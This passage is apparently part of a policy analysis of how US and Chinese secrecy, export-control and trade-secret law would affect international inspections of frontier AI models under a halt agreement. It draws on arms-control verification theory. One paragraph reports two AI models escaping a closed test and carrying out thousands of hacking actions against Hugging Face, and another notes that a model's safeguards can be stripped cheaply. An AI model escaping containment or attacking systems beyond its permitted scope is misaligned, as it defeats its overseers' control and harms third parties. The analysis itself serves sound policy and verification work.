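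Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He thinks export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself, but might also cover particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Even on his view, banning all remote use would need further justification, for example that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers.

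The courts never settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once Commerce had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal doubts are strongest about supervised use, in which an inspector would only ask questions, and much weaker about the weights and training code needed for a more thorough examination. A developer with doubts would still probably obey, because wilfully breaking export law can bring up to twenty years in prison and the company's defence would depend on how a judge read an untested rule.

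Semafor reported that US officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. An inspection body that employed Chinese officials would probably worry them more. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June is a useful model for an inspection. He named the organisations he trusted in an annex and cleared their foreign employees too, without a new law or a separate licence for each person. If the government wanted to admit an international body, Commerce could use the same method to remove at least the export-control obstacle.

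### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which was supposed to make government review voluntary. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. This decision is close to a national version of the capability finding in the halt example, except that it leads to a review rather than a stop, and an intelligence agency makes it in secret.

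Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They may also help the government choose those partners. The order makes this access subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These terms are meant to protect the developer's secrets while officials have the model, so they do not by themselves turn those secrets into the government's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that participants may face probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that collecting such details in federal systems gives hackers a new target.

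The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. But it left Commerce's existing powers in place, and Lutnick used them against Anthropic ten days later. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in practice. A separate Just Security essay argues that an openly mandatory scheme would fail in court, because the order invokes no statute that could support one. Both descriptions can be true, because officials who can't require every developer to seek approval can still punish one that doesn't as a warning to the others.

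Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their August deadline and then declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The framework is therefore neither a trade secret nor, under the order, a state secret. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

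Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials might add open-weight models later.

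Access logs of this kind could help an international inspector establish which model the developer had tested and whether anyone had changed it since. But the leaks did not make clear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, that was still unclear in mid-October, when the framework remained unpublished, and so was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

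Supporters of the secrecy cite national security and say that the framework is still changing. They have a good case for classifying the benchmark itself. Hickok (2026), a critic, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the benchmark were published, developers could also train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons don't extend easily to the rules for who gets access and when. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Hickok adds that even a model's own developers might not learn its result if they lack security clearances.

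The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several federal agencies over the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Twelve days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had produced 132 pages of records that revealed very little. A foreign inspector is unlikely to get the rules by asking if outsiders in Washington have to go to court for them.

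### What a foreign inspector could get, and from whom

Suppose the international body in the halt example sends a Chinese inspector to the American company. The inspector asks for the model's score on the NSA's classified benchmark, its weights, a record of the computing used to train it, and an incident report from a government agency that used it.

| Request | Rule that applies | Who could permit disclosure |
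|---|---|---|
| Score on the classified benchmark | Ordinary classification, because the government produced the score | The NSA or the White House; the developer could not |
| Model weights | Trade-secret law, plus export controls if the inspector or the model needs a licence | The developer, and Commerce where a licence is necessary |
| Training-compute record | Mainly trade-secret law | Usually the developer alone |
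| Incident report from government use | Ordinary classification, if the work was classified | The agency that used the model |

The score would answer the inspector's question most directly, and it is probably the hardest item to get. Under the order, officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer that receives a classified score has no right to pass it on. American agencies give classified information to some foreign governments, normally under agreements about how to protect it, but the United States has no such agreement with China. The developer could still run its own hacking tests and offer the results, as long as they revealed nothing about the classified tests. The inspector would then have to trust tests the developer chose, even though the NSA had a better answer.

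The developer owns the weights, so it must agree before an inspector can see them. If it had already published them, the inspector could download them. Otherwise, whether a licence was needed would depend on the inspector and on what Commerce had decided. Existing rules would require one for an inspector with ties to Chinese military intelligence. For anyone else, Commerce could quickly impose a requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic, and a model that was very good at hacking would be an obvious candidate. A sensible developer would therefore ask Commerce before the inspector arrived. If the company had built a special version for the NSA, it would also need to check whether its contract made that version the government's information.

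The training-compute record should be easier to disclose. Officials cannot classify it merely because it is revealing. A simple summary of chip-hours would probably not count as controlled technology, because nobody could build a model from it. Detailed logs are riskier, since they may contain settings or code that show how the company trains its models. The company could remove those parts and disclose the rest without government permission, unless some of the jobs were for classified government work. A company that sells to the military might still hesitate, because the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk over a contract dispute.

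Whether a developer can share an incident report depends on whose systems the incident happened on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face, in its own analysis, counted 17,600 hacking actions over about five days. Both companies could discuss the incident because it had happened on their own systems. If the models had escaped from a classified network, the agency running it could have classified the report, and the developer might never have received a copy. HSF Kramer cites a news report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. A full account would be excellent evidence of what the model can do, but it would also show a Chinese inspector where those systems were weak. Only the agency running the systems could release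 the account, and the agency would have little reason to do so while any of the weaknesses remained.

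## How Chinese law and policy turn company secrets into state secrets

Suppose the two countries in the halt example swap places, so that a Chinese company has finished the suspect model and the international body sends an American inspector. Chinese officials, unlike American officials, can classify research that a company funded itself.

The main statute is the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), whose revised version took effect on 1 May 2024. It defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Science and technology is one of the seven categories of state secrets. The harm from a leak can be economic or diplomatic as well as military, and the definition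 does not depend on who did the research or paid for it.

Under rules that the science ministry and the secrecy administration issued in 2015, a technology can qualify as a state secret if leaking it would reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology. A leading AI developer could argue that its best training methods meet this test, since they are trade secrets for much the same reason. The rules exclude technology that is already public, which probably includes the published weights of open-weight models.

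A private company can't normally classify its own research. The national secrecy administration sets the scope of state secrets, alone or with other central bodies, and the Central Military Commission does so for military secrets. Central and provincial authorities can then classify particular items at any of three levels, while city authorities can use only the lower two. According to *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, central authorities may also delegate this power downwards in limited circumstances, such as an emergency. If any of these authorities classified a developer's training code, the developer would have to guard it, because the law requires every company and citizen to protect state secrets. There seems to be no public record of officials classifying a private developer's model, though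 they would have little reason to announce it.

The revision also requires state bodies, and companies with access to state secrets, to protect data that might become a state secret when combined with other data. An inspector who gathered computing records from every Chinese developer would be combining data in this way. One company's chip-hours may be an ordinary trade secret, but the national total would show how much computing power China has.

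Article 64 adds a lower tier called "work secrets". This is information that government bodies and related entities produce or obtain in their work, and that could do harm if leaked even though it is not a state secret. The legislature left the detailed rules for later. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, compares work secrets to the "controlled unclassified information" that US agencies hold, and argues that the revision targets officials rather than foreign companies. That reading fits the wording, but an inspector would want some of the officials' papers too. If a ministry had tested the Chinese company's model, the ministry's report could be a work secret even if nobody had classified it.

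### Two cases in which the label changed

Checking its files for secrecy markings before an inspection would not fully protect a developer. When Chinese investigators suspect a leak, they ask the national or a provincial secrecy administration to certify whether the information is a state secret, and the certificate can come after the disclosure. Under a 2001 Supreme People's Court interpretation, a person can be guilty of passing state secrets abroad even if the material was unmarked, provided they knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests. The penalty can be life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death.

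The geologist Xue Feng went to prison under these rules. Xue, a Chinese-born American citizen, worked for IHS, an American company that sells information about the energy industry. He arranged for IHS to buy a database on more than 30,000 oil and gas wells belonging to Chinese state companies, which the authorities classified only after the sale. Xue maintained that the database was a commercial product of a kind that oil companies everywhere buy. Security officers detained him in November 2007, and in July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years. He lost his appeal and stayed in prison until China deported him in April 2015.

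In the Rio Tinto case, by contrast, an accusation about state secrets became one about commercial secrets. In July 2009, state security officers detained four of the mining company's Shanghai staff, including Stern Hu, an Australian who ran its iron-ore business in China, while the company was negotiating that year's iron-ore prices with Chinese steelmakers. Officials first accused the four of stealing state secrets. About five weeks later they reduced the accusation to bribery and obtaining commercial secrets, which reportedly included the steelmakers' negotiating plans. In March 2010 a Shanghai court convicted all four and sentenced them to between seven and fourteen years in prison, much of it for bribery. The court heard the commercial-secrets part of the case behind closed doors and kept Australian diplomats out.

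So officials could treat the same kind of business information as a state secret in July and a trade secret in August. Days before the verdict, the agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies issued rules that formally connected the two categories. If the scope of state secrets expands to cover one of those companies' commercial secrets, the company must have the information reclassified through the legal procedure.

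Both cases concerned state-dominated industries, and the 2010 rules don't cover private companies such as DeepSeek. The courts may also have had evidence that outsiders never saw. But a Chinese executive deciding whether to show a file to an American inspector would have to consider whether officials might later label it a state secret. Xue's case suggests that it would be a poor defence to argue that the information had been for sale.

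### Trade secrets and Article 36

Most of a Chinese developer's files are probably still trade secrets. New rules on trade secrets took effect on 1 June 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026), the rules expressly cover algorithms, computer programs and source code, along with data from failed experiments if it has commercial value. A developer's records of failed training runs would qualify, and an inspector could learn a good deal from them about what the company had been trying to build. The rules also apply to infringement outside China that harms Chinese businesses.

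A company may still invite an inspector in, since the owner of a trade secret may disclose it, but these laws make it difficult for an employee to report a hidden model. Under the new rules, giving a company's secrets to state authorities to report a crime or protect national security is not infringement. Morgan Lewis describes that exemption as covering state authorities and statutory bodies with administrative functions, which probably excludes an international inspector. Since 2021 it has also been a crime to supply trade secrets unlawfully to foreign organisations, punishable in serious cases by five years or more in prison.

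Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law bars anyone in China, including companies, from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, so the ban covers model weights and test results. If a violation has serious consequences, regulators can fine the company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its business licence.

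It is unclear whether Article 36 would reach an international inspection body. The wording fits another country's prosecutors or regulators, but an organisation that China had joined by treaty may not count as foreign, and finding that a model has a certain capability may not count as law enforcement. The case for applying the article is stronger if the finding automatically obliges the company to stop training, or if the inspector is an American official on loan who reports to Washington. China's long dispute with the United States over audit inspections doesn't settle the question, because it involved a national regulator.

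The question may matter less than it seems. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in line with the treaties China has signed, so a halt agreement could name the approving authority and grant approval in advance. Without such a clause, any sensible company would ask for permission even if its lawyers thought the wording didn't require it. Approval under Article 36 would not release state secrets, however, because the Data Security Law leaves those to the State Secrets Law.

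### Controls on researchers, investment and sales

The laws described so far apply to every industry. Since 2025 the government has added measures aimed at AI, some of which it has not published.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it could mean for an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and travel limits | Press reports from unnamed sources | Interviews with researchers would have to take place in China |
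| Clearance for US investment | Press reports of instructions to certain companies | Fewer foreigners with a legitimate view inside the company |
| Ban on Meta's purchase of Manus | Official decision, carried out | A developer could not escape Chinese control by moving abroad |
| Treating leaks of AI technology as a national-security offence | Press report of talks, from unnamed sources | Staff would be afraid to speak to inspectors |
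| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft | Some weights and methods could not leave China without a licence, or at all |
| Registration before exporting those technologies | Binding since 16 October | Officials would learn of a planned transfer in advance |

The travel limits became public in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. Journalists reported that the company's staff were handing over their passports. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that the entrepreneurs might leak technical information, or that the US government might detain them for diplomatic leverage. In 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the limits had spread to other private developers.

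According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, the formal justification is that the researchers' work could give them access to information that may be a state or commercial secret. Under the State Secrets Law, the authorities can stop people who have handled state secrets from leaving the country for a period after they change jobs. Protecting an employer's trade secrets is a much weaker reason for keeping someone in the country, but a researcher who has surrendered a passport cannot leave in either case. Employers sometimes present the limits as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and no court reviews them.

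The Next Web reports that in late April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and several other agencies told leading AI companies not to accept US capital without clearance. The companies included Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. Investors usually examine a company's plans and finances before they buy, so the instruction limits what Americans learn about Chinese developers as well as what they own.

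The government acted much more openly over Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the sequence of events. Manus developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation less than two weeks later. In April 2026, the planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again.

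Manus is the best recent example of the Chinese government overriding an owner's decision about its secrets. The owners wanted to sell the company and its technology and had found a buyer, but officials used investment law to stop them. As far as is publicly known, officials never declared anything a state secret. They might similarly resist an AI developer that wanted to open its files to an inspector, even if the developer legally owned everything in them.

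### From the July talks to the October draft

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had been meeting large technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to Nusca's summary of the report, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026), the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and leaking or stealing the technology could become a national-security offence. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that officials asked whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Chinese companies.

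All of this came from anonymous sources. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* noted at the time that officials had decided nothing and published no rule, and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. If the proposed offence made leaking a private company's training method a national-security crime, the method would have much of the legal protection of a state secret without an official having to classify it. The commerce ministry could not create such a crime by itself, because under Chinese law only the national legislature can.

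The commerce ministry could revise its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It published a draft revision jointly with the science ministry on 16 October (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) shows that the previous revision, in July 2025, added a technology for making battery materials. China leads in batteries and solar panels, so the list protects commercial advantages as well as military ones.

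The draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the Data Security Law's most sensitive category, which covers data related to national security and the lifelines of the economy. It would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code.

A longer list of technologies would need a licence. It includes AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities and models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. According to 荣, a large model would also need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

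- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the Biden administration's abandoned rule
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights
- its capability ranks in the world's top ten.

The last condition is a crude capability test that compares a model with everyone else's. A model could drop off the list because foreign competitors had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before. A conditional halt would need a fixed threshold instead.

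The exemptions are wide. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's text of a question-and-answer session with the ministry. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, but installing it on someone else's servers abroad would count as an export. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls, and a company that wants to publish a restricted technology would get an automatic licence. The ministry also promises easier terms for exports that are needed for technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

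The public comment period ended on 15 November, and the revision was still a draft in early December. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of publication. They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and gained the right to release technology openly and license it overseas (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company had confirmed the claim.

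The draft restricts inspectors less than the US order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two models even for remote use. An American could send test questions to a restricted Chinese model over the internet without a technology-export licence. Reading the weights on the company's own machines in Beijing might not count as an export under the catalogue either, if nothing left the country, though this is less certain because China's separate Export Control Law also covers supplying controlled items to foreigners. Taking a copy of the weights out of the country is much more likely to be prohibited. If the model in the halt example really could break into well-defended networks, the technology behind it might well be on the banned list.

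The ministry also reserved the power to require registration in "other" situations by issuing a notice. It could thus make an inspection subject to the rules with little warning, much as the US Commerce Department did with its letter to Anthropic.

### State money and military ties

Chinese developers vary widely in their financial ties to the state. Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in March 2025 from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Stan mentions reports that it raised $15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. A small holding of this kind gives officials information about the company and a say in its decisions, which the US government didn't get with its much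 larger stake in Intel.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report that described a more uniform pattern. It concluded that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing are helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. According to the foreword, the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The report's evidence came from hearings, classified briefings and government advisories, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Outsiders can't check the classified evidence, and the committees' two Republican chairmen want Congress to restrict Chinese models.

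According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the report also cites procurement records showing that the Chinese military wanted servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The military has used such models in cyber training and explored running them on isolated networks to write software. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

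Before the report came out, the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI developers were deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasted them with Anthropic, which had put engineers inside the National Security Agency. It called the Chinese system "state steering". Officials can direct a company through data rules, model registration, procurement and access to computing, so they have little need to take it over. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who made the company valuable.

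The procurement records are weaker evidence against this account than they appear. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight model, so the military's use of it does not show that DeepSeek helped. The visits to Zhipu are better evidence of a direct relationship, but they concern one company and could have been anything from a sales pitch to a joint project. On the public evidence, most Chinese developers are better described as steered by the state than as military contractors, though Zhipu may be an exception. The classified annex to the House report might justify a different view.

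What counts as secret depends on how the cyber unit got the model. If Zhipu had built a special version for the unit, the Central Military Commission's rules could make that version a military secret, which no civilian ministry could show to an inspector. If the military had only downloaded the public weights, its own records would be secret but the company's files would not be. An inspector would want to know which had happened, but that might also be secret.

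### Publishing the weights while guarding everything else

Chinese developers publish much of what these measures protect. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have released the weights of leading models, with government encouragement. The House report cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and describes the releases as a strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Releasing weights also attracts users and outside developers, which helps companies that have less computing power than their American rivals.

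Releasing models with open weights has become riskier as the models have improved. The House report recounts that in September 2026 an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release only five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. In July, Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) had noted that foreigners could use a powerful Chinese open-weight model to attack China itself. At the time, Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release. But Trivium also warned that cutting off access to new models could ruin China's competitive position abroad.

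The October draft leaves this tension largely in place. According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The controls cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but exempt the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max because they are already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, is exempt for the same reason. As under US export rules, publishing a restricted model frees it from the controls, and the licence a Chinese company needs to publish one is supposed to be automatic. This makes more sense if the main aim is to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring exclusive control of a Chinese company's technology, as Meta nearly did with Manus, than it does as a security policy.

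A company also can't take back model weights once it has published them, and foreign testers already examine Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone in China. But the developer's other data stays inside the company, where it can be subject to the secrecy law, the travel limits and the export catalogue.

The government's best chance to keep a model secret therefore comes between the end of training and publication. Even with an automatic licence, the ministry would learn that a release was coming, and officials could then call the company or move the technology to the banned list. They would have most reason to do so if the model was exceptionally good at hacking. The international body might then be unable to test the model it was worried about, even if it could freely test every other Chinese model.

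## Why a government may refuse inspection of a company whose secrets it treats as its own

Both governments can now stop inspectors from seeing a model even if its developer is willing to show it, but it is less clear whether they would want to. A government that signs a conditional halt needs to know whether its rival is complying, and it will normally have to let inspectors into its own developers in return. Political scientists have studied this bargain for weapons, and their work helps explain what changes when a government treats a company's secrets as its own.

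### Why inspections can be too revealing

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspection because inspectors learn more than they came to check. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why rivals rarely avoid arms races, even though arms races are expensive and both sides should usually prefer to settle their disputes without one. The standard explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. They think this is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

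In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Slightly simplified, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ G

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is what the cheating state loses if it is caught, and G is its expected net gain from trying.

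The inequality sets a minimum for τ, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies may be enough to meet it. If they are not, the state has to admit inspectors, who raise τ but also give the rival an advantage in any later conflict. τ therefore also has a maximum, the security requirement, above which the rival would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

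The obstacle to a halt is what inspectors would learn beyond whether a state is complying. If inspections revealed only compliance, there would be no limit on how much inspection a state would accept, and the United States and China could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust between them is therefore not enough to rule out a halt.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures their size, not how often fear of exposure was decisive. The cases also concern armies and weapons factories rather than private companies.

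But the theory predicts that inspection will be safest in an open country where civilian firms with no security role run the relevant sites, and most dangerous in a closed country where the military runs them, because the military keeps other secrets there. When a developer takes on classified work, its sites start to resemble military ones in this respect, even if its shareholders stay the same.

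One of the model's assumptions fits AI badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that succeeds in arming will reveal its new weapons, because they bring bargaining power. A government with an AI system that is exceptionally good at hacking might prefer to hide it, since a rival that knew about it would repair its own networks. Arming successfully would then no longer reveal that the state had cheated, and the condition becomes τR ≥ G. For the same stakes, inspectors would have to be more reliable than in the original model.

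### Why AI looks like a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two features of a technology that can make this problem worse, which are how hard it is for an outsider to tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and compared the results with the record of arms control.

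| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: good prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology: almost no agreements |

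Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right box a "dead zone". Only one of its five technologies, biotechnology, has an arms control agreement, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance. Five is a small sample, but they also found officials giving the predicted reasons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could pose "an unacceptable risk" of disclosing information.

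Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military systems will look like civilian ones unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and governments will fear that even a limited inspection could expose other military systems or commercial products. They suggest that states limit how others use AI instead of what others build. That would avoid much of the inspection problem, but nobody could respond to a violation until the damage was done, whereas a conditional halt is supposed to stop the dangerous model from being built.

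Their forecast is a weaker argument against a halt than it seems, because they were writing about controls on military AI. A halt would cover any model above the threshold, so inspectors would not need to know whether its use would be military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman similarly note in a footnote that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motorised vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a limit on military ones. Such a ban would have cost the economy enormously, and a halt would also sacrifice civilian benefits.

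A broad ban doesn't solve the disclosure problem, though, because an inspector checking whether a model can break into networks still has to examine a system that may also serve hospitals, banks and spies. Harack and colleagues, who are more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe, judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort, using equipment that protects secrets.

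Vaynman and Volpe also explain how a trade secret can become a security concern without anyone classifying it. They assume that governments care most about their armed forces and nearly as much about economic power, and note that industrial espionage becomes a security risk when it makes a rival more powerful.

### A rule for admitting inspectors

A simple rule, much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model, can combine these considerations. A government admits inspectors if

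B(d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>0</sub>) > p(aC + S)

The left side is what the government gains. B is the value of catching a rival's breach, d<sub>0</sub> is the chance of catching it without mutual inspection, and d<sub>1</sub> is the chance with it. The right side is what the government expects to lose, where p is the chance that the inspection leaks secrets and C is the company's loss from a leak. The government counts a share a of that loss as its own, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. S is the separate harm to national security.

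Even without inspections, d<sub>0</sub> is above zero. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows a promise from Cold War agreements that neither side will interfere with the other's satellites and remote sensing, and it also relies on other intelligence. But satellites can find a data centre without showing what the models inside can do, so d<sub>0</sub> is probably low for a capability threshold. Spying also affects S, which should include only what the rival does not already know, because, as Harack and colleagues point out, an inspection can't reveal anything extra if the rival's spies already have it all.

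When a company becomes a national champion, a tends to rise because the government sees the company's losses as national losses. S rises if the company also does military or intelligence work. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the rule works. In every row, B and C are 100 and d<sub>0</sub> is 0.3.

| Situation | a | S | p | d<sub>1</sub> | Gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
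| Ordinary company | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 8 | Admit |
| Government counts the company's whole loss | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 24 | Admit |
| Company holds important military secrets | 0.2 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 44 | Admit, narrowly |
| Both of these changes | 1 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 60 | Refuse |
| Both changes, with managed access | 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 35 | 30 | Admit, narrowly |

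For the ordinary company, inspection raises the chance of catching the rival from 30% to 80%, which is worth 100 × 0.5 = 50. The government counts only a fifth of the company's loss, so its own expected loss is 0.2 × (0.2 × 100 + 20) = 8, and it should admit the inspectors. If the government counts the company's whole loss and the security loss rises to 200, its expected loss becomes 0.2 × (100 + 200) = 60. That exceeds the benefit of 50, so it should refuse.

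Neither change produces a refusal by itself. With these numbers, a government that cared about the company's profits as much as its shareholders do would still admit inspectors if little else was at stake. The company's potential loss would have to more than double, to over 230, before commercial secrets led the government to refuse. Military secrets raise the government's potential loss much faster. That fits the history of arms control described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), in which negotiators have had to prevent leaks that threaten security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets.

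In the last row, managed access halves the risk of a leak but also makes a breach harder to detect, so d<sub>1</sub> falls to 0.65. The gain of 35 only just exceeds the loss of 30, and if the leak risk were 12% instead of 10%, the government would refuse again.

Inspection requires both states to gain more from it than they lose. Suppose the last row describes the United States, and China's numbers are the same except that it already has a 40% chance of catching an American breach. This could easily be true, since American developers fight lawsuits in open court and their employees talk to reporters. China would then gain only 25 from inspection and lose 30, so it refuses. The United States then can't inspect China either, even though it would have accepted the terms.

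Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage and therefore favoured inspections that the Soviet Union resisted. They show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm. In their model, one side can also reward the other for complying, so Washington could try to make up China's shortfall with a concession on something else, such as chip exports.

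### What the rule leaves out

An inspection can leave both governments better off and still be too weak to prevent cheating. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the other side caught it training a forbidden model, and expects to gain 70 by trying. If it can keep a successful model secret, inspectors need at least a 70% chance of catching it to deter it. In the table, full inspection has an 80% chance, which is enough, but managed access has only 65%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading checks, so the true figure could be lower still.

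The rule also depends on knowing S, but an inspection body could rarely tell a real military secret from an excuse. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a presumed violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This would discourage excuses, but it could also lead to serious mistakes. In Coe and Vaynman's account, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of banned weapons, when Saddam Hussein was mostly trying to protect his regime from overthrow.

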